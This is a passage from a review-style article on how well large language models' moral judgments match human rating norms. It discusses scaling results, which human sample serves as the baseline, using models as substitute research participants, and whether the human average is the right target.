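The newest of these replications finds that larger models match people more closely, but that the improvement is slow. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations with between 0.27 billion and about a trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. For each, it measured the straight-line distance between the model's nine effects and the human ones (the square root of the sum of the squared differences). This distance is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.10,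 so a model ten times larger is about 21% closer to people. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model about 1,000 times larger.

Size accounts for only half of the variation between models, and Takemoto had to rely on estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models because the companies don't publish parameter counts. Reasoning models were closer to people than other models of the same size, especially among the smaller ones. After he controlled for size, newer models were no closer than older ones, but nearly all of them came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The distance measure can also give the same score to a model that exaggerates every human preference and one that reverses a few of them.

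## Whose average is the model being compared with?

The human endorsement rate for a trolley dilemma depends heavily on who answers and how researchers ask the question. Ratings on a scale vary in the same way, but this is easier to overlook because studies of models usually report a single figure for "humans", which comes from one group of people who answered in one language in one year.

### Twenty-one models against one American sample

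Kirgis gave the Moral Foundations Vignettes to 21 models from six providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and compared their ratings with the American means published in 2015. For each provider and foundation, he calculated the gap as a mean signed error, which is the average of the model's rating minus the human mean (m − h) over all of the provider's ratings for that foundation.

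The models ranked the foundations in roughly the same order as humans did, but they were harsher than the Americans on care, fairness and liberty and more lenient on the other three. OpenAI's models were especially lenient on disloyalty. Kirgis calls this a liberal slant, because American liberals stress care and fairness while conservatives give more equal weight to all the foundations.

In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues gave 90 of the vignettes, including all 16 on loyalty, to six American, French and Chinese models, five times each. The loyalty vignettes averaged 1.50 across the six models, 1.30 for GPT-4 and 1.19 for Claude. People's average in 2015 was 2.0, so the six models together averaged about 0.5 lower and Claude about 0.8 lower.

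Chance variation in the human ratings can't explain a gap of that size. If ratings of a scene have a standard deviation of about 1.1, the mean of 30 raters has a standard error of 0.2, and averaging 16 scenes cuts that to roughly 0.05. But adding more raters of the same kind would not correct for how the raters were chosen. The 2015 sample's age limit and political quotas mean it is not nationally representative, although Kirgis describes it that way.

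He also reports that larger and more capable models are further from the human average. He used principal component analysis to reduce each model's foundation scores to two coordinates, then placed the models and the human sample on one map. The horizontal axis mostly reflects loyalty, and the vertical axis contrasts sanctity with fairness and liberty. The more capable and recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the human sample than those companies' smaller or earlier models. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it.

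This trend is less certain than the gaps. Kirgis inferred it from the map, without a numerical measure of capability or a statistical test. He writes in his results that it holds for "almost all" providers, but drops the "almost" in his conclusions. Other evidence points the opposite way. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Abdulhai and colleagues in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely, and Takemoto found the same on the Moral Machine. These studies used different questions, and a model can get better at ranking acts while its ratings of disloyalty drift away from people's. All of Kirgis's models date from 2025 or earlier, so his map does not show where current models would fall.

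Kirgis acknowledges that he used few vignettes, few answers per model and only one human sample, and that he could not tell which stage of training produced the gaps. He suggests that loyalty may often conflict with honesty, which companies train for directly. In one loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year, and the joke may well be true. Kirgis recommends combining several human samples into a better baseline, and some suitable samples already exist.

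### The same scenes in São Paulo

Marques, Clifford and colleagues (2020), in *Translation and validation of the Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFVs)*, translated 90 of the scenes into Brazilian Portuguese and collected ratings from 494 university students in São Paulo. Small wording choices mattered. In an early draft, a man told his fiancée that she "should" switch to his political party, and the team restored "has to" because the weaker verb made the act less wrong. In another scene, a girl calls someone too ugly to be a varsity cheerleader. Brazil has no real equivalent, so the team tried "too ugly to be a model". The developers of the original set thought this was milder, and the published version has "too ugly to get into a party".

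The team then compared the students with the Americans who had rated the full English set. The table puts the result next to Kirgis's.

| Foundation | São Paulo students, compared with Americans | Kirgis's models, compared with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harsher | Harsher |
| Fairness | Harsher | Harsher |
| Liberty | Harsher | Harsher |
| Sanctity | More lenient | More lenient |
| Loyalty | About the same | More lenient |
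| Authority | About the same | More lenient |

On four of the six foundations, the students differ from the Americans in the same direction as the models do. Compared with the São Paulo students, the models would look less harsh about care, fairness and liberty, and might even look more lenient. The difference on liberty is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations of people's average scores. The models would still look lenient about loyalty and authority, so that part of Kirgis's result depends less on the choice of baseline.

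Marques and colleagues warn that culture, wording and the make-up of the samples could all have produced the differences. The students had an average age of about 23, and the team thinks they were probably more left-wing than the Americans, although it had no comparable measure of politics. Neither the students' ratings nor those of the 2015 raters represent a national average. Some students commented that certain sanctity scenes were strange but not wrong, because the person could do the act in private without harming anyone.

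### Order and level

People elsewhere may rank the acts in the same order as the original raters, and may also give them the same scores. The evidence is much better for order, which Awad and colleagues found to be the same for the switch and the push across 42 countries.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues had 25 hospital employees in Tehran, all with university-level education, rate 150 of Knutson's everyday vignettes on the original 13 scales. Four psychiatrists had judged only four of the 150 implausible in Iran, which is good evidence that the stories make sense there. The paper's title calls moral judgments in Iran and the United States "mostly similar", but this refers to the factor analysis, not to the scores themselves. The scales fell into the same three groups as in the United States, except that the scale for how social an event was did not clearly belong to any of them.

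A factor analysis of this kind depends on which scales rise and fall together, not on how high the ratings are. If every Iranian had rated every act a point more harshly, the factors would have been the same. The study therefore doesn't show that a model could be tested in Farsi against the American means. Means from twenty-five raters would also be imprecise for single vignettes.

Some vignettes need new content before people in another country can rate them, like the ambassador scene that Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues adapted for Polish women. Their version keeps the disloyalty, but Poland's history with Germany may make the insult worse than in the original. Writing new material locally avoids this problem. For *Different judgment frameworks for moral compliance and moral violation*, researchers in Japan wrote 390 episodes and recruited 1,555 people aged 18 to 78, so that at least 100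 rated each episode. However, researchers can't compare these norms item by item with those from another country.

### Do norms from 2010 to 2015 still hold?

The youngest people who rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes are now about 30. At least one of the scenes is also dated. It is a harmless control about someone who uses an old rotary phone and refuses to buy a new one.

In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed pairs of these vignettes to 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States and asked which act was worse. The poll used 74 vignettes, covering every foundation except liberty. On average, people in both countries judged violations of care, fairness and sanctity to be worse than violations of loyalty and authority. That is consistent with the 2015 norms, so the broad order still held seven years later, in Britain as well as the United States.

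In Britain, a scene's moral foundation explained only 38% of the differences in severity between scenes, and in the United States 31%. A model could therefore rank the foundations correctly and still get most of the differences between scenes wrong.

Paired comparisons also cannot reveal a change in level. If Americans had become half a point stricter about everything since 2015, they would still have chosen the same act from each pair. Kirgis's gaps are differences in level, so the 2022 data neither confirm nor undermine them. That would take new 0-to-4 ratings of the same scenes from comparable Americans.

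A norm can also be specific to a short period. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues collected their ratings in 2021, just after Poland tightened its abortion law and during large protests. Nobody knows whether the same women would have rated a man who controls his wife's clothing as harshly a year earlier.

### Can a model switch averages?

A researcher could ask the model about a particular country instead of choosing one human average. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues did this in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025), using general topics such as divorce and cheating on taxes rather than vignettes. For most models, they compared the probabilities of sentences such as "In [country], divorce is always justifiable" and "never justifiable". They correlated the results with country averages from the World Values Survey (55 countries) and a Pew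 Research Center survey (39 countries).

Many older or smaller models had correlations near or below zero. On the World Values Survey, the correlation was −0.33 for Llama 2 70B and 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did substantially better than the older models, but the team asked them for a number directly, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. The team also recoded missing survey answers as 0 on a scale that starts at 1. If those zeros stayed in the averages, countries where many people skipped a question look stricter than they are.

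*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025), which tested mostly older and smaller models, reports that the models' moral judgments were more uniform and more liberal than the survey responses, with most topics treated as more acceptable than people consider them. Larger size and training in several languages made no notable difference.

Asking in another language does not reliably change whose average a model reflects, either. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, models rated 24 vignettes in nine languages. For 15 of these, the right judgment could depend on how a country's institutions work, and the other nine were controls. If prompting in a language drew on its speakers' experience, ratings should have differed more between languages on those 15 than on the controls, but they did not. Refusals complicate the comparison because the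 researchers averaged whichever models had answered, so the figures for different languages sometimes come from different sets of models. GPT-4o refused some of the institutional vignettes in Mandarin and Japanese, and DeepSeek refused some in Mandarin.

### An average that describes nobody

Even within one country, the mean depends on how many people from each group took part. With two groups,

overall mean = w × (mean of group A) + (1 − w) × (mean of group B)

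where w is group A's share of the sample. Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues' study contains an extreme example, though it comes from statements about abortion and not from a vignette. On a scale from 1 to 5, the 332 women who called themselves pro-choice supported a full right to abortion at 4.42 on average. The 147 pro-life women averaged 1.83. Since w is 0.69, the overall mean is 3.62.

A model that answered 3.6 would match that mean almost perfectly, but it would be 0.8 points from the pro-choice women's mean and 1.8 from the other group's. A model that answered 4.4 would match the pro-choice women almost exactly, yet it would appear to be wrong by 0.8. If the two groups had been equal in size, the overall mean would have been 3.13, and the first model's answer would have looked about half a point too favourable. The pro-choice share of 0.69 reflects who happened to be recruited through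 social media and a university website.

The same women's ratings of the vignettes were much closer together. The table uses the study's 1-to-5 scale, and the last column shows how much of the variation in ratings a woman's position on abortion explains.

| Kind of violation | Pro-choice women | Pro-life women | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | 4.34 | 4.00 | 4.4% |
| Care (physical harm) | 4.60 | 4.36 | 2.9% |
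| Care (emotional harm) | 4.46 | 4.20 | 2.4% |
| Loyalty | 3.24 | 3.52 | 1.6% |
| Sanctity | 3.90 | 3.96 | Too small to be reliable |

If the groups had been the same size, every overall mean in the table would be within 0.17 points of both groups' means. Nearly all the disagreement was among women on the same side. In São Paulo, political views were also weakly related to the ratings. The strongest correlation with social conservatism was 0.26, for authority, which accounts for about 7% of the variation. In the YouGov data, even Americans at opposite ends of the political scale ranked the acts in much the same order.

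This agreement is partly built in, because the Moral Foundations Vignettes were written to avoid overtly political content and references to particular social groups. A blended mean is therefore a fairly safe target for these scenes, but that is no reason to trust one for euthanasia, abortion or any other subject on which a society is divided.

In São Paulo, ratings of disloyalty correlated with social conservatism at 0.21. If the relationship is linear and people's average loyalty ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, as they did in Poland, a group one standard deviation more liberal than average would rate disloyalty only 0.2 points less wrong. To match the models' 0.5-point leniency in Oliver and colleagues' data, a group would have to be more than two standard deviations more liberal than average. Although this calculation applies figures from two countries to a gap measured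 against a third, it suggests that the models' loyalty ratings differ from the average in the same direction as liberals' ratings, but by more than a typical liberal group's would.

Correlations would not show which group a model resembles, since GPT-3.5 correlated highly with men, women and every age group in Dillion and colleagues' first study. Showing this requires the signed difference between the model's ratings and each group's average ratings.

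### What people declare and how they rate

The average also depends on the instrument. The older Moral Foundations Questionnaire asks about abstract principles, such as how relevant it is to right and wrong whether someone suffered emotionally, while the vignettes describe concrete violations. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) tested GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 on both. Each model was reasonably consistent within either instrument, but in most cases its questionnaire answers explained less than 8% of the variation in its ratings of the vignettes, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

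The word "hypocrites" is too strong, because people show a milder form of the same mismatch between questionnaire answers and vignette ratings. Among the Polish women, the correlation between questionnaire and vignette scores for the same foundation ranged from 0.25 for emotional care to 0.51 for loyalty. The pro-life women reported far more concern for sanctity than the pro-choice women did (4.17 against 3.12 on a scale from 1 to 6), yet the two groups rated the sanctity violations almost identically.

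The models' low correlation may also have a simpler explanation. Two instruments correlate only if respondents differ in stable ways. If the "respondents" are repeated runs of one system, most of the variation between them is random, so one instrument could hardly predict the other even if the model's values were perfectly coherent. Comparing many different models would be a fairer test of whether stated principles go with ratings of specific cases.

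Questionnaire norms and vignette norms are not interchangeable for testing a model. When YouGov presented the questionnaire's items to Americans in pairs in 2023, care and fairness ranked above sanctity, whereas sanctity had been roughly level with them in the vignette ratings. A model that rated sanctity well below care would match people on the questionnaire but not on the vignettes.

### Which sets allow a breakdown by group?

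| Human data | Raters | Groups that a later user can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Mickelberg and colleagues' statements | 100 Americans per statement | Men, women and age groups |
| Moral Foundations Vignettes, 2015 | Americans aged 18 to 40 | None from the printed means |
| São Paulo version | 494 students | Political views, by foundation |
| Polish selection of 21 scenes | 479 women | Views on abortion, religious practice and political views |
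| YouGov pairs, 2022 | 3,973 people in Britain and the United States | Country and political views, for order only |
| Knutson's vignettes, 2010 | 30 adults | Too few raters to divide |
| Christensen and colleagues' dilemmas | 43 students | Too few raters to divide |
| Awad and colleagues' trolley cases | 70,000 website visitors | Country, and age, sex and education for about 20,000 |

The second study in the Moral Foundations Vignettes paper recorded participants' political views. Its ratings could show whether models rate each scene more like liberals or more like conservatives, which the published means cannot show.

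Dividing the raters into groups makes each mean less precise. The mean rating of Mickelberg and colleagues' elevator statement has a standard error of 0.16 with 100 raters. If those raters were split into five age groups of 20, each group's mean would have a standard error of about 0.37, so two groups could easily differ by half a point by chance. Comparisons between groups are therefore more reliable when they average over many vignettes of one kind, as in the Polish and Brazilian studies, than when they concern a single act.

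## What does agreement with human ratings show about a model?

A model's ratings may match the averages of a suitable group of people as closely as a second sample from that group would. A researcher who wants to use the model in place of participants still needs the match to hold for vignettes that nobody has rated yet, and one who wants to study the model's moral judgment still needs to know what produces the ratings.

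### Standing in for participants

Dillion and colleagues suggested three uses for models in moral psychology: generating and refining hypotheses, trying out test items before the main study, and corroborating human data. *Using large language models to facilitate academic work in the psychological sciences* points out that they advised using models as participants only for certain topics, tasks, research stages and samples.

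Piloting new vignettes is the easiest use of a model's ratings to defend. A team that has written 400 vignettes may want 60 that are spread evenly from harmless to terrible. A model whose ratings correlate with people's at 0.95 can make a first selection cheaply, and most of its mistakes will show up when people rate the chosen 60.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, replied that none of the three uses replaces human participants. Researchers never needed participants to think up hypotheses, and they need human data before a model can corroborate it. Piloting is partly a way to find out whether people misread an item, and a model that reads well won't make the same mistakes. For instance, people often misread Imbue's reworded scenarios, while GPT-4 got most of them right, so a pilot on GPT-4 would have missed the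 problem.

Their main argument concerns a new vignette that has no human ratings. If the model gives a surprising answer, people might judge the act the same way, or the model might have reacted to a quirk of the wording, and the only way to find out is to ask people. The second is a real possibility, since GPT-4o-mini condemned shaving an elder's beard almost as harshly as cutting it off to shame him.

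A defender can answer that scientists don't recheck every reading of an instrument with a good record on new cases. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) provides the best record of this kind. It covers 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated the participants' answers, and the effects in the simulated data correlated strongly with the real ones. The correlations stayed high for studies that had not been published or posted by the end of the model's training data, so recall can't explain them.

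*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), which describes an earlier report of this work, gives the correlation as 0.85 but notes low correlations for field experiments and for effects that differ between demographic groups. According to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, and combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

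Models' record of predicting how survey messages affect Americans is good evidence against the claim that a model's prediction about a new case is worthless without new human data. But that record doesn't cover ratings of single moral vignettes. On vignettes, models did well on the scenarios that Dillion, Liu and colleagues altered and badly on the near-identical pairs used by Schröder and colleagues, so success on one kind of new item doesn't guarantee success on another.

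In the usual practice, which Hullman and colleagues call "validate-then-simulate", researchers show that a model matches people on some items, then use it alone on others. In a blog post, *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman explains that a good match isn't enough, because even small errors can mislead if they correlate with what the researcher is studying. Suppose people rate violations of care and loyalty equally wrong, at 2.5, and a model rates them 2.8 and 2.2, erring in the direction that Kirgis found. The model's overall average is exactly right, but it has a gap of 0.6 between the two foundations where people have none.

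She recommends using a small human sample to correct the model instead. In its simplest form, the correction is

corrected mean = model's mean over all vignettes + average of (human rating − model rating) over the vignettes that people rated

If a model's ratings of 1,000 vignettes average −1.5, and people rate a random 100 of them 0.4 points higher on average than the model does, the corrected mean is −1.1. The sample is random because a hand-picked one might not show the model's typical error. The correction applies only to the average, so it doesn't give a trustworthy rating for any one of the other 900 vignettes, which someone looking for ready-made norms would want.

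In the demonstrations Hullman knows of, adding model answers raised the effective size of human samples by no more than about 15%, so 100 people became as informative as at most about 115. The gain is small because individual answers are hard to predict. With an unlimited supply of model answers, the best possible gain is a factor of 1 / (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation of the model's answers with individual people's answers, not with average answers. A gain of 15% corresponds to a ρ of about 0.36.

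Norming studies could still save money by collecting fewer human ratings. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* suggests collecting five per word instead of ten and combining them with a model's. It warns that without human ratings as a baseline, such datasets could drift towards the models' biases.

Harding and colleagues allow that a model's answer can slightly raise or lower a researcher's confidence in a hypothesis, but they object that many sources can do that without counting as experimental data. They also argue that better models would not remove the need for human participants, because training text records past opinion and moral views change, sometimes quickly, as American attitudes to LGBT issues did in the 2000s. Published norms go out of date too, as those from 2010 to 2015 may have done, but a new human sample would reveal the change, which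 asking an old model again would not.

### The same judgment of character, different motives

Researchers who study a model itself, rather than use it to replace human participants, may still conclude too much from its agreement with human ratings. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* lists "interpreting alignment as explanation" among the mistakes in this field. Two studies from 2026 show this problem in moral judgment.

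In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, the whistleblowing study mentioned earlier, Wu and Dreher used a story set in a hospital, where Dr Schmitt bills an insurer for treatments that never took place. A colleague, Dr Bauer, finds out and either keeps quiet or tells the hospital's compliance department, a regulator or a national newspaper. Each respondent read one of these endings, rated Dr Bauer's character on 16 traits, and answered 12 questions about four possible motives: duty, helping others, self-interest and hostility. All the ratings used a six-point scale.

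The human answers came from two published samples of 125 and 742 people. For each sample, five models each simulated 200 respondents per ending, with ages, genders and student status chosen to resemble those of the real respondents.

The models' average character ratings correlated with those of the smaller sample at 0.90 to 0.95. A correlation over only four averages can be high even when a model misses an important contrast. Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.92 even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for silence (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

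The next table gives the change in the average rating, in scale points, when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any way instead of keeping silent.

| Rating | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good character | 1.23 | 1.12 | 2.27 | 2.21 | 0.62 | 2.61 |
| Duty | 2.55 | 1.74 | 3.62 | 4.95 | 0.62 | 3.93 |
| Helping others | −0.01 | 1.74 | 2.60 | 2.15 | 0.65 | 3.52 |
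| Self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
| Hostility | 0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | 0.49 | 0.26 | −0.38 |

People and models both rated Dr Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud. Every model also rated reporting as a sign of a greater wish to help others, but people did not, so this difference can't be explained by models exaggerating human judgments. People attributed more hostility to someone who reported a colleague, while three of the models attributed less. A psychologist studying why people mistrust whistleblowers would find little of that mistrust in these models.

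People who saw more hostility in Dr Bauer also gave a lower character rating. This link was weaker in four of the five models, but that finding is less secure because the models' ratings clustered near the top of the scale, which weakens any such link. Wu and Dreher used a single story and did not preregister their analyses.

### The same verdict, different grounds

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study. It uses 500 short cases from ETHICS, an existing test of moral judgment, with 100 from each of the test's five parts. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each case, as did seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2. In three parts of the test, annotators and models also chose their reasons from a fixed list.

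Those three leading models gave the annotators' majority verdict in 88% to 89% of cases, but their reasons matched the annotators' less well. Where respondents could tick several principles, such as harm or promise-keeping, the table gives the number that both the model and the annotators ticked, divided by the number that either ticked. Where respondents had to choose one option, it gives the share of cases in which the model and the annotators chose the same one.

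| Reason | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind bad excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| What is wrong with an excuse | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone does or doesn't deserve something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Machidon and colleagues stress that the models agreed with one another much more than with people. The first column shows that two people often gave different reasons when answering for themselves. A person and a model agreed only somewhat less than two people did, so low overlap between a model's reasons and a person's doesn't alone show that models reason strangely.

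The better evidence is that the models' reasons leaned consistently in one direction. People most often marked excuses "irrelevant" to the duty (38% of choices), while the leading models most often marked them "morally wrong" (57%). In one case, someone who is asked about paying cash at a toll booth says there is no need because the car is stolen. Everyone rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it morally wrong. That label is true of the theft but doesn't address whether a thief has to pay.

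For everyday wrongs, the leading models cited disrespect more often than people did (26% of mentions against 18%) and cited broken promises and dishonesty less often. These differences could affect how the models judge new cases. For example, a model that treats a broken promise mainly as rudeness might excuse someone who breaks a promise politely, though the study did not test this.

Five annotators, all from a broadly Central European background, are too few to represent people in general, and one annotator's habits could noticeably shift the percentages. The reasons that people and models give also don't reveal what produced their verdicts.

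### Noticing what matters

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar's *Beyond Verdicts* surveys 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference such as crowd ratings or expert opinion. Only 33 asked the models for justifications, and 27 assessed the quality of the reasoning.

The three researchers object most strongly to the test cases. By their count, only one paper gave a model raw material from which it had to pick out the morally relevant details. In normed vignettes, the writers have already picked them out. The elevator statement contains little besides a closing door and an elderly neighbour, so nobody has to work out what matters. Snoswell and colleagues propose testing which features a model notices in a situation that includes irrelevant details, and how it weighs them.

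*Discerning What Matters*, which the same three wrote with Hendy and Guyot, tried this in two experiments. For each vignette, people and six models listed the morally relevant features, divided 100 points among those features by importance, gave reasons, reached a conclusion, and named any further information that would help. In each experiment, nearly 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and judged which did each step better.

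The first experiment used 12 vignettes from earlier research. The second used the 12 new ones, after the team had removed morally loaded language and added irrelevant details. The table shows the published scores converted into the chance that an assessor would prefer a model's choice of features to the human one. A dash marks a difference too small to be reliable.

| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
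|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

Four models beat people at spotting features in the published vignettes, but none did in the new ones, and three did worse than people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash were also worse than people at weighing the features of the new vignettes. No model differed reliably from people in giving reasons or drawing conclusions.

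The clutter may have contributed to the reversal, but the experiments don't show that it was the only cause. The models may have seen the published vignettes in training, so the new ones may also have been less familiar. The team also chose the best human answer to each vignette, which raised the standard for the models. In the second experiment, assessors rated professional philosophers' answers no higher than the public's. Philosophers may be no better at such cases, or the assessors may not have been able to recognize better answers.

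Lazar has since argued for a more favourable view of models. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined MoReBench, a set of dilemmas for which philosophers had written checklists of points that a good analysis should cover. Strong models' free-form answers had covered only about 60% to 75% of each checklist. Zhu and Lazar thought the comparison unfair because the philosophers had written checklists and the models essays. When they asked three leading models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas, these contained 84% to 89% of the philosophers' points.

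One analysis found that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After a model rewrote these criteria more generally, the average score of 13 models' original answers rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

The checklist result is good evidence that current models know which considerations matter in a dilemma. The rewriting result is harder to interpret, because a more general criterion is also easier to meet. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0 after the rewriting, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Small models may reason well about such cases, or the rewritten checklists may no longer separate good answers from mediocre ones. Automated judges did all the scoring.

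Zhu and Lazar also limit their claim to curated dilemmas, and say that a model could write a good checklist and still fail where it has to discern what matters for itself. Their study therefore doesn't overturn the second experiment in *Discerning What Matters*, but it uses much newer models, which may not share Claude 3.7 Sonnet's weakness.

### What accepting a sacrifice means

Researchers often call a yes to the footbridge case "utilitarian" and describe people or models who say yes more often as more utilitarian. Utilitarianism is the view that everyone should always do whatever produces the most welfare overall, counting each person's welfare equally. Kahane (2015), in *Sidetracked by trolleys*, argues that sacrificial dilemmas like this one don't measure agreement with this view.

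A utilitarian would have to sacrifice one person to save two, or fifty to save fifty-one. Kahane thinks hardly anyone who would push the stranger to save five would agree to that. A utilitarian also holds that the sacrifice is required, while most people who accept it think only that it is permissible. Kahane and his colleagues compared how readily people accept these sacrifices with measures of impartial concern, such as willingness to give money to people in poor countries, and found either no relation or a negative one.

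He offers a simpler explanation. Most people have a rule against harming others and also think they should save lives in an emergency. Neither rule is absolute, so people weigh one against the other, and some decide that saving five lives justifies the push.

The same reasoning applies to models. All four of Himmelreich's models said yes to diverting the trolley, but this does not show that they are committed to maximising welfare. A researcher could test for that commitment by asking whether a model says that one person must be sacrificed to save two, or whether it denies that parents have any right to put their own children first. Comparisons of endorsement rates are still valid under Kahane's argument. A model that says yes far more often than people do differs from them about when killing is acceptable, even if it is not committed to maximising welfare.

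### Is the human average right?

So far the human average has served as the target. When a researcher asks a model how Americans would rate an act, the American average is the correct answer by definition. It isn't necessarily the correct answer to how wrong the act is, because it only shows what a group of people thought.

*Discerning What Matters* compares matching human moral ratings with matching people's answers in mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to arithmetic questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, and nobody would call it good at arithmetic. The parallel is imperfect because morality has no agreed method of proof, but average moral judgments can still be wrong. American opinion on LGBT issues changed so much that a model matching the average before the change would have failed to match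 the average after it, and where the two conflict, at least one of the averages was wrong.

Majority verdicts can contradict one another even when each rater is consistent, as Snoswell and colleagues point out. Suppose three raters agree that a lie is wrong exactly when it is both harmful and unjustified. The first judges a particular lie harmful and unjustified, the second judges it harmful but justified, and the third judges it harmless but unjustified. Most raters then judge the lie harmful and most judge it unjustified, but most also judge that it is not wrong.

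| Rater | Was the lie harmful? | Was it unjustified? | Was it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but most judge the lie harmful, most judge it unjustified, and most judge it not wrong. A model that matched every majority verdict would contradict the rule, accepted by all three raters, that a harmful and unjustified lie is wrong.

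A gap between a model and the human average may therefore be a fault or an improvement, and the size of the gap doesn't show which. GPT-4 gave more weight than people did to carefully considered consent, which brought its answer closer to the usual view in medical ethics. No moral view would support GPT-4o-mini's condemnation of a runner for running on the marathon course in order to win. The leniency about disloyalty that Kirgis found is harder to classify. Someone who thinks that loyalty often shields wrongdoing may welcome it, while someone who thinks that people owe special duties to their family or country will not, and collecting more ratings wouldn't settle that disagreement.

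Snoswell and colleagues would replace the average with a test of whether a model is reasonable, meaning that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it justifies them adequately, it treats similar cases alike, and its mistakes are understandable. Only 10 of the 69 papers they surveyed assessed whether verdicts were reasonable in this sense, while 28 checked consistency, which requires no human ratings.

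Human ratings can still help mark out the range of acceptable answers. If nearly everyone condemns arson at the community hall, a model that approves of it is almost certainly wrong, but a model that sides with 40% of people on a divided case may have good reasons. However, the range of human answers can differ from the range of reasonable ones. Careless ratings can falsely suggest that a minority approves of an act, and they may explain the wide spread for the babysitter vignette.
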